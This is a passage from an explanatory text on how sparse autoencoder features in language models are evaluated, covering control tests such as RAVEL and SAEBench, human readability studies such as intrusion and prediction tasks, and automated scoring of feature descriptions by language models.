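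The result also depends on the examples. If the data contrast politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians, because few random words refer to people.

A poor score at $k = 1$ is ambiguous too. Suppose one neuron can't identify athletes but ten together can. The ten might each respond to many unrelated things and identify athletes only in combination, which would be superposition. Or each might respond to one sport, in which case the neurons are readable and the label is too broad. Gurnee and colleagues point out that we can tell these cases apart by checking whether the neurons are active for the same athletes or different ones.

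*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to SAE latents as part of a benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders did best when the probe could use only one latent, although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other types.

### Moving Paris to Japan

To test control, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the model has to know the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The test for a feature that supposedly represents the country goes as follows:

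1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the city's name.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in, but replace the feature's value with the one recorded for Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Make the same replacement in a prompt that asks what people in Paris speak. The answer should still be French.

This kind of replacement is called an *interchange intervention*. The "feature" can be a group of latents or a subspace with several dimensions, so the test doesn't require a single latent for each attribute.

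The *cause* score is the proportion of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other city's value. The *isolation* score is the proportion of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The disentanglement score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Suppose that the replacement moves Paris to Japan in 80% of trials. The language stays French in only 30%, but the other four attributes are unchanged in 90%. The isolation score is then $(0.3 + 4 \times 0.9)/5 = 0.78$ and the disentanglement score is 0.79, which seems fairly high even though the edit usually changes the language too.

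Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. For the SAE, they trained a classifier to predict each attribute and transferred the latents that it relied on. They compared this with principal component analysis and with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses labelled interventions to learn a subspace that changes the target attribute. Their own extension, MDAS, also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes alone. These are the disentanglement scores, in per cent:

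| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE's score is even less impressive than it looks, because by these definitions an intervention with no effect would score 50%. Its cause score would be 0, and its isolation score would be 1 as long as the model answered correctly to begin with. Huang and colleagues mostly used prompts for which it did. The average also doesn't show whether an edit does too little or too much, so both scores are needed. Transferring more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

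However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. DAS and MDAS learn directly from interventions, whereas the SAE learns without labels. The classifier then selects latents that predict an attribute, which may not be the ones that control it. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction can also change the model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues later used a version of the test that learns from interventions which latents to transfer, and Matryoshka autoencoders again did best among the SAEs.

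Some of the entanglement may be in the language model itself. All five methods that used labels had trouble with the same pairs, and country and language were among the hardest to separate. MDAS could separate language from continent but not from country. Also, a city's country determines its continent. If changing Paris's country to Japan led the model to place Paris in Asia, the isolation score would fall, even though that inference is sensible and we might not want a feature that prevents it.

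An edit can also succeed by changing only some of the latents that represent a concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added tests that set latents to zero, which should remove a concept completely only if the experimenter has found all of its latents. In one, *targeted probe perturbation*, they train a probe for each of several classes, set the latents most relevant to one class to zero (typically 20 of them), and check whether only that class's probe gets worse. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on this test. The test doesn't run the rest of the language model, so it measures how well the SAE's latents separate the classes, not how well changing them controls the model's output. On several tasks in SAEBench, simpler baseline methods beat SAEs.

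### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

An SAE might fail a control test because its dictionary is bad or because no dictionary could pass. To distinguish these cases, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a second dictionary from labels as a reference. They used *indirect object identification*, a task that other researchers had already studied in detail in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary".

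Three attributes describe each sentence: the name of the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. The label-based dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For example, the vector for Mary as recipient is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

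Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives a good approximation of the activation $a$. To change the recipient to Mike, we subtract one vector and add another:

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Mike}}.$$

The SAE's edits follow a looser rule. For each sentence, a search algorithm can remove and add features, up to a fixed number, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target sentence's. It can choose different features each time, and they don't have to be human-readable. In both cases, an edit succeeds if the model predicts the same name as it does when the whole activation is replaced.

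In the 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs controlled the model less well than the label-based dictionary. SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed more features than the dictionary did. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 features or more, and they did no better than an SAE trained on the task with its decoder directions frozen at their random initial values.

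The 2025 version is more favourable, finding that two newer types, TopK and *Gated* autoencoders, were competitive with the label-based dictionary. A Gated autoencoder decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, attributes some of the difference to the original experiments, which were mostly exploratory and not designed to get the best performance out of the SAEs. The forum post *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports that Gated autoencoders steered the model better than ordinary ones in all cases, and that TopK autoencoders did better still in most.

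So the early negative result was at least partly due to the particular SAEs tested. But the good results come from SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself. Those sentences differ in only a few ways, so the SAEs have far fewer concepts to separate than they would in ordinary text. The tests also measure only which name the model predicts, so they can miss side effects on anything else.

Even with such simple data, the SAE features didn't always match the labels. SAEs tended to split an attribute with two values, such as the order of the names, into many features. In one part of the model that represented both names, the SAEs learned features for individual recipients but few for the repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipient's contribution to the activations, features for the repeated names appeared. This suggests that an SAE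 can miss a concept the model uses because another concept in the same part of the model has a larger effect on the activations.

### Four concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested tracking and control on the same features. They used a set of grammar rules with probabilities to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

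- *voice:* active or passive
- *tense:* present or past
- *sentiment:* positive, neutral or negative
- *domain:* news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. By adding copies of positive sentences about science, the team could set the correlation between "positive" and "science" in the SAEs' training data anywhere from 0 to 1.

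They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, without changing their weights. They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on each model, along with two less common types. *SpADE* activates latents according to their distance from the input, which lets it represent concepts with more irregular shapes. A *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of single activations. They also tested public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text, and compared the results with those of probes trained on the labels.

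The probes had the highest mean correlation coefficients until the correlation between the concepts reached about 0.9. SSAEs and TopK autoencoders were generally the best of the SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and the public SAEs did about as well. The SSAEs' scores hardly changed as the concepts became more correlated, but the scores of the probes and SpADE began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5.

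All the SAEs scored well below the probes because they spread each concept over many features, which made completeness low. Most features still tracked a single concept, and disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high. The disentanglement score may be somewhat inflated, since Joshi and colleagues found that it can rise with the number of latents even when every latent is a mixture.

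Mueller and colleagues trained $k$-sparse probes on the latents to find out how many features it takes to represent a concept. For most types of SAE, performance began to level off at about ten features. For ReLU autoencoders, it was still improving between 10 and 50. That's a lot for a distinction as simple as past and present, and a researcher who looks only at the best feature will miss part of how the dictionary represents the concept.

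### What happened when they steered

These scores suggest that steering a concept's best feature might have too little effect on that concept, but it shouldn't affect the others much. Mueller and colleagues tested this by taking the feature that correlated most strongly with each value, such as "past", and setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how the *log-odds* of every value changed. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$.)

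Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The team defined two ratios:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}.$$

Selectivity is the ratio of a feature's effect on its target concept to its total effect on the other concepts. Independence is the ratio of that same effect on the target to the total effect that the other concepts' features have on it. Both totals leave out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Either ratio is 1 when the intended effect equals the sum of the unintended ones, and can exceed 1.

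The table gives the mean selectivity over all features, with the best feature's selectivity in brackets.

| SAE type | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
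| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally increased the target value, but it also changed many others. In ten of the twelve settings, even the best feature affected its target less than it affected the other concepts combined. Mean independence was similarly low, between 0.23 and 0.76. Correlation in the training data can't be the main cause, because mean selectivity was low even when the correlation was only 0.1, and often rose when the correlation was higher.

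A selectivity below 1 can still mean that a feature affects its target much more than any other concept value. A feature for positive sentiment should leave eight other values unchanged: two for voice, two for tense and four for domain. If it raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and changes each of the eight by 0.5, its selectivity is only $2/4 = 0.5$, even though the intended effect is four times as large as each side effect. For this feature, a selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 would mean about 15%. Testing more concepts would add side effects to the sum and lower the ratio, so we can't compare these numbers with scores from a test that uses a different list of concepts.

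The ReLU results also come from autoencoders that were hardly sparse. Roughly 40 to 50% of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with less than 1% for the public SAEs. The TopK autoencoders were much sparser and had the highest mean selectivity in all four combinations of model and correlation.

### Why the effects add up but don't stay separate

Perhaps the features had side effects because they interfered with each other. To check, Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call two features *disjoint* if the two agree:

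$$\Delta_j(\text{both}) = \Delta_j(\text{first alone}) + \Delta_j(\text{second alone}).$$

The sums of the individual effects predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. So the features hardly interacted, even though each one changed several concepts.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds. In an ordinary SAE, changing latent $i$ by an amount $c_i$ adds $c_i d_i$ to the activation vector, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. (The team added the reconstruction error back in, so nothing else changes.) If the rest of the model and the probe respond roughly linearly, the effect on value $j$ is

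$$\Delta_{ij} \approx c_i\, g_j \cdot d_i,$$

where $g_j$ is the direction in which value $j$ increases fastest. Steering two features adds two vectors, and a linear response to a sum is the sum of the responses. Selectivity requires something else, namely that $g_j \cdot d_i$ is close to zero for every value $j$ of the other concepts.

Suppose a positive-sentiment feature has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a science feature has the direction $(0, 1)$. The log-odds of "positive" increase along $(1, 0.5)$ and those of "science" along $(0.4, 1)$.

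| Added to the activations | Change in "positive" | Change in "science" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature, $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 0.8 |
| Science feature, $(0, 2)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Both, $(2, 2)$ | 3 | 2.8 |

The two directions are perpendicular and their effects add exactly, but each feature still changes both concepts. Even two features with the same direction would pass the additivity test if the response were linear. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that the features are separate. This evidence is weakest for the SSAEs, which work on the model's final layer. The probe is a linear function of that layer's activations, so we expect the effects to add whatever the directions are.

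High disentanglement scores don't guarantee selective steering either, because the scores depend on when a latent is active, whereas steering depends on how its decoder direction affects later layers. A latent may be active only on positive sentences, yet steering with its decoder direction may make the model favour scientific topics. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the features that best detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output.

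They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by *gradient attribution*, which estimates how strongly each feature affects the probe's output for the target. These features had much larger effects on the target, but their selectivity was, if anything, slightly lower. This rules out the simplest explanation, that correlation had picked the wrong features. But gradient attribution selects features for their effect on the target without accounting for side effects, so there might be a more selective feature that neither method would choose. Both experiments also steered one feature at a time, although most concepts were spread over about ten.

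The evidence best supports the claim that a dictionary can score highly for disentanglement without giving separate control. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since it comes from four concepts and sentences generated from a grammar. Most of it also depends on probes instead of the text that the models write. The probes were at chance level for unrelated concepts on normal sentences, but they might respond to activations that contain a feature at five times its usual maximum in ways that the model's output would not. The few examples of generated text do show recognisable changes. After "Once upon a time," the unsteered Gemma-2-2B wrote about buying a box of pencils, but with its science feature turned up it wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder.

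## How is it tested whether a person can read a feature?

Researchers test separation by looking for features that match concepts they can label, but to test readability they start from the features and measure what people can do with them. People may have to spot an item that doesn't belong, predict what will activate a feature, adjust features to reach a goal, or judge how well an explanation fits. These tasks require different abilities, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

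### Finding the word that doesn't belong

The intrusion test comes from work on *topic models*, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. A topic gives every word a probability, and people usually interpret it by reading its most probable words. Researchers used to show a few examples or just assert that their topics were meaningful. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves* to measure whether topics are meaningful to people.

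"Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" tested topics by showing people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people couldn't pick it out because it was a rare word. Most people would pick "apple" as the intruder from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and will be right one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

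Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia, and eight online workers did each task. The correlated topic model was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but it did worst on the human tasks. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with lower intrusion scores. The test itself may be part of the reason, because a correlated topic model learns topics that are related to each other, and an intruder from a related topic is harder to spot.

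A fairly readable topic can also get a low score. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one person found the real intruder. The topic scored below chance, even though four of its five words clearly belong together.

Later studies applied the test to word vectors. Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues both made sparse word vectors from dense ones, before SAEs were used on language models. They showed people the top words of a single coordinate along with an intruder. In both studies, people found the intruder more often with the sparse vectors than with the original dense ones.

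People can find an intruder if a feature's strongest items have something in common, even if they can't say what it is and don't know when else the feature is active. Chang and colleagues used a second task to test whether topics fit particular documents. People read a document's title and first few sentences, then saw four topics and had to pick the one the model had not assigned to the document. They agreed with the model on an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but much less on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

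### Predicting which image activates a unit

If people understand a feature, they should be able to predict its response to something new. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit in their study applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image, and they averaged its response over all positions. In the main version of the task:

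1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Two new photographs appear, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant chooses the one that they think activates the unit more strongly.

Participants would be right half the time by guessing. With photographs as references, ten participants were right 92% of the time. With synthetic images, which an algorithm had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they were right 82% of the time. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images.

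Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the units came from a published selection of especially interpretable ones or were chosen at random, which is some evidence that the published examples are representative.

Participants might predict correctly without being able to describe the feature, for example by matching colours or textures they can't name. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right image, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. They also designed the task to be as easy as possible, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

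*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units are easier for people to read in larger models and in models trained on more data. More units might reduce the need to store features in superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, so there was reason to hope that scale would help. Thirty people judged each of 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images.

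With photographs as references, every model scored about 80%. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs did slightly worse. An 89-million-parameter model is small by current standards, though Zimmermann and colleagues think other models are unlikely to change the result much. Testing only individual units is a more serious limitation, because if a larger model has more readable features along other directions, this experiment would miss them.

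They also found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how easy it is to read. SAE training rewards this kind of sparsity. The result comes from ordinary units, not SAE latents, but it is a reason not to treat sparsity as evidence of readability.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can control a model's latents. Participants saw a target image and an image produced by the model, with a slider for each latent. They had to move the sliders until the two images agreed by at least 90%, and could give up after 30 seconds. This task measures whether a person can use the latents, not whether a network relies on them.

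Ross and colleagues used synthetic data with known factors, so they could compare the disentanglement scores with people's success. The two data sets were dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave, with five factors that include the line's slope and the wave's frequency. For each data set, 15 people tried an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latents were the true factors.

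| Data set | Model | Disentanglement (DCI) | MIG | Targets rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% |

Models with higher scores were easier to use on both data sets. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors is large and statistically clear, but it is less certain that the VAE falls between them. Three models per data set are also too few to show that small differences in a score matter to people.

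The two VAEs had the same DCI disentanglement score, but people rated the dSprites VAE almost as difficult to use as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors. The Sinelines VAE had one latent for the slope of the line and another for its height. In the dSprites VAE, two latents moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found confusing. This is another form of the problem with Network B's axes.

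Participants might have succeeded more often with some models only because those models can produce fewer images, which makes random adjustments more likely to hit the target. Results on handwritten digits, where people needed only 75% agreement, suggest that this is not the full explanation. A β-TCVAE trained partly on digit labels reconstructed images more accurately than an unlabelled one, so it could probably produce a wider range of images. Yet people rebuilt 73% of the targets with it, compared with 62% for the unlabelled β-TCVAE and 38% for an ordinary autoencoder. The partly labelled model's advantage came largely from a control that let people choose the digit.

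Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, and could type a label for each latent. They labelled the digit control "number", "digit" or "class". For one latent of the unlabelled β-TCVAE, the labels included "shrinking horizontally", "paint white" and "0-1". One student had a physical sense of what some of that model's latents did, but found that "there's not an agreed upon word for it". So people can learn to control a latent they can't describe.

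For comparison, Ross and colleagues also ran a prediction task. People saw examples of low, medium and high values of one latent, then had to say which group a new example belonged to. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The autoencoder's examples within a group often looked alike, so people could match pictures without understanding the latent. Some of the true factors were hard because examples from different groups looked alike. The lowest and highest values of a wave's phase, for instance, look nearly the same because a full cycle brings the wave back to where it started. So prediction accuracy can depend more on how the examples look than on whether people understand the latent.

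Sliders avoid this problem but don't suit large dictionaries. Ross and colleagues suspect that even 100 latents would be too many unless only a few mattered at a time. Sliders are also hard to use with an SAE because its decoder produces an activation vector, which a person can't compare with a target by eye.

### Rating features against a rubric

Bricken and colleagues used a simpler method to compare SAE features with neurons, because they trusted no measure more than human judgement. One team member scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and took examples from every interval. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

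The rater first formed an interpretation from the examples and from the words that the feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. The score was the sum of these points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the words made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those words don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
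| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the third criterion leave no misfits to assess under the fourth. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by a somewhat generous rater. The absolute scores are less reliable. They come from one member of the team, so we can't tell whether someone else would have agreed. The rater also judged each interpretation against the examples that had suggested it, whereas a prediction task uses new ones. The sample excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active.

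The total also combines readability with evidence about the feature's effects. A feature that is active in a perfectly clear context but makes unrelated words more likely could still score 11. We need the points for each criterion to know which claim a high score supports.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs in two 2024 papers, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and *Jumping Ahead*. Blind raters found the new SAEs' features about as readable as those of other SAEs. Both studies compared SAEs with other SAEs, so they don't add to the evidence that SAE features are more readable than neurons.

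### Matching units to a list of concepts

People can also do the labelling in advance. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled images in which people had marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. They then marked the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and compared the two. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the unit's regions and $C$ is the set of pixels that show the concept, the match is

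$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|},$$

or the overlap as a share of the total area the two sets cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 300 pixels, dogs cover 500, and the two overlap in 100. The match is $100/700 \approx 0.14$, so the unit counts as a dog detector, although two thirds of the area it responds to doesn't show a dog.

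The method needs no new human judgements for each unit, which made it practical to compare whole layers. Bau and colleagues used it to test whether a network's own axes are easier to read than others. They rotated a layer's axes at random, which preserves all its information, and found that far fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit afterwards. Readability in that network therefore depended on the choice of axes and not just on the layer's information.

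The method can find only what is on its fixed list, so a unit that responds to something easy to describe but missing from the list counts as unreadable. Ross and colleagues call the approach highly effective but point out that most data sets lack the dense labels it requires.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Most of these methods show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations, and that their other meanings appear only at weaker ones.

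Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with less extreme photographs on two models. The reference images stayed the same, but the two new photographs came from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell close to chance there. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy.

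This might be unfair if a unit's strongest responses differed in kind from the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That makes a sharp division unlikely, but a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could still have a smooth distribution.

The remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. They found that strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones, and their Arabic feature was likewise far more specific when strongly active. This may be because the SAE's direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one, which makes the feature respond weakly to other things. Their sampling still favours strong activations, because it counts each interval of activation strength equally even though weak activations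 are usually much more common. A median of 12 therefore describes a typical interval rather than a typical activation.

### Patterns that come from the data set

Even a clear pattern in the examples may depend on which texts they came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top examples were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

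Each of these patterns looks convincing on its own, and neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. These are the shares of groups in which both, neither or only one of them found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both | Neither | Only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
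| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random selection | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Across four data sets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns for the same neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT places similar sentences close together in clusters. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it are likely to come from the same cluster, so they have something in common. Another data set occupies a different part of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction. To check that the data sets occupy different regions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, and it could tell the four data sets apart with high accuracy.

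Some patterns do hold over a wider range. For example, a word may become steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia sets, but for only 7.4% in both. If the trends in the two data sets were unrelated, we would expect about 6% of pairs to show them in both by chance, so most of these trends seem to be specific to one data set.

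They recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets. This would expose a neuron like 221, but a feature might respond to different-looking sentences for a reason nobody has recognised yet. Failing to find a common pattern is therefore weaker evidence than finding that a proposed pattern makes wrong predictions.

The results for random directions seem to conflict with Network Dissection, in which rotated axes matched far fewer concepts. But a person who looks at ten sentences can accept any pattern, whereas Network Dissection required a match with a concept from a fixed list over a whole data set. The networks also differ, and the axes of BERT's last layer may stand out less from other directions than the axes of an image classifier do.

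### When raters disagree

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about random sentences, which suggests that disagreement between raters can be a sign that a pattern isn't really there. A study with a single rater can't detect such disagreement. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study also differed widely in how intuitive they found the synthetic images, even though the images helped them predict a unit's response.

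Researchers can make results less dependent on opinion by using several raters who don't know what they are rating, reporting how often the raters agree, and including random examples as a baseline. Tasks with a correct answer also help, though people may find the answer by matching pictures without understanding the feature. Online studies also need to check that participants are paying attention. Zimmermann and colleagues used practice trials and deliberately obvious questions, and kept only about 76,000 of their more than 130,000 responses for the main data set.

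By one estimate, testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about \$25,000. At the same cost per unit, testing the roughly 12 million active features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about \$43 million.

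## Can a language model read the features for us?

Researchers usually avoid the cost of human raters by using language models for the whole job. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. This makes labeling every feature in a large dictionary practical. But a score based on these predictions measures how useful the description is to a language model, which may differ from how readable the feature is to a person.

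### From examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach and used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on ten million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
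2. Show a second model, the *explainer*, 40 short passages in which the feature is active. The active tokens are marked, with their strengths listed. The explainer writes a description.
3. Give the description and some other passages to a third model, the *scorer*, which predicts where the feature is active.

One feature was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return.

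The two methods differ mainly in the last step. Bills and colleagues used *simulation*, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the neuron responds to every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues replaced this with simpler yes-or-no tasks. In *detection*, the scorer predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. An SAE latent is zero on almost every token, so the scorer mostly has to predict whether it is active, not how strongly.

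Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in texts about physics, but its description says only that it is active on "the". In fuzzing, the scorer can tell whether the right word is marked, so the description scores well. In detection, almost every passage contains "the", so the scorer almost always answers yes and is right only about half the time.

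Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 passages per feature, costs \$588 for detection, \$676 for fuzzing and \$3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Writing the descriptions costs about \$200 per million features. At these rates, describing the roughly 12 million active features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary and scoring them by both detection and fuzzing would cost about \$154,000, compared with \$43 million for human testing.

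OpenAI's post "Language models can explain neurons in language models" reports that the vast majority of neuron descriptions scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues later found that descriptions by Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones. SAE features also scored much higher than neurons, although features from randomly initialised networks can score well too.

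### The description "never active"

Suppose a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, and we test its description on 1,000 tokens chosen at random. The chance that none of them activates the feature is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

The description "never active" would get a perfect score about 90% of the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the sample mentions neither, a description that leaves out Los Angeles still gets a perfect score, and the test doesn't detect that the feature is polysemantic.

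Zhang and Wang direct this criticism at yes-or-no scoring in general, but it applies only if the passages are a random sample. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions, they scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so "never active" would score 50%.

Balancing also changes what the score measures. Suppose a scorer using a description answers yes for 95% of active tokens and 1% of inactive ones. On a balanced set, it is right 97% of the time. But if a million tokens of ordinary text contain only 100 active ones, the scorer finds 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its positive predictions are correct. A balanced score therefore measures how well a description separates active tokens from inactive ones, but not how often the feature is active on text that fits the description.

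The choice of active passages matters too. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but missed many weaker activations. A test that uses only the strongest activations would not detect those misses. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more of the feature's activity but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

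### Looking for counterexamples

Random inactive passages rarely show that a description is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. The simulation score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, and with 100 random inactive passages it is still less than 10%.

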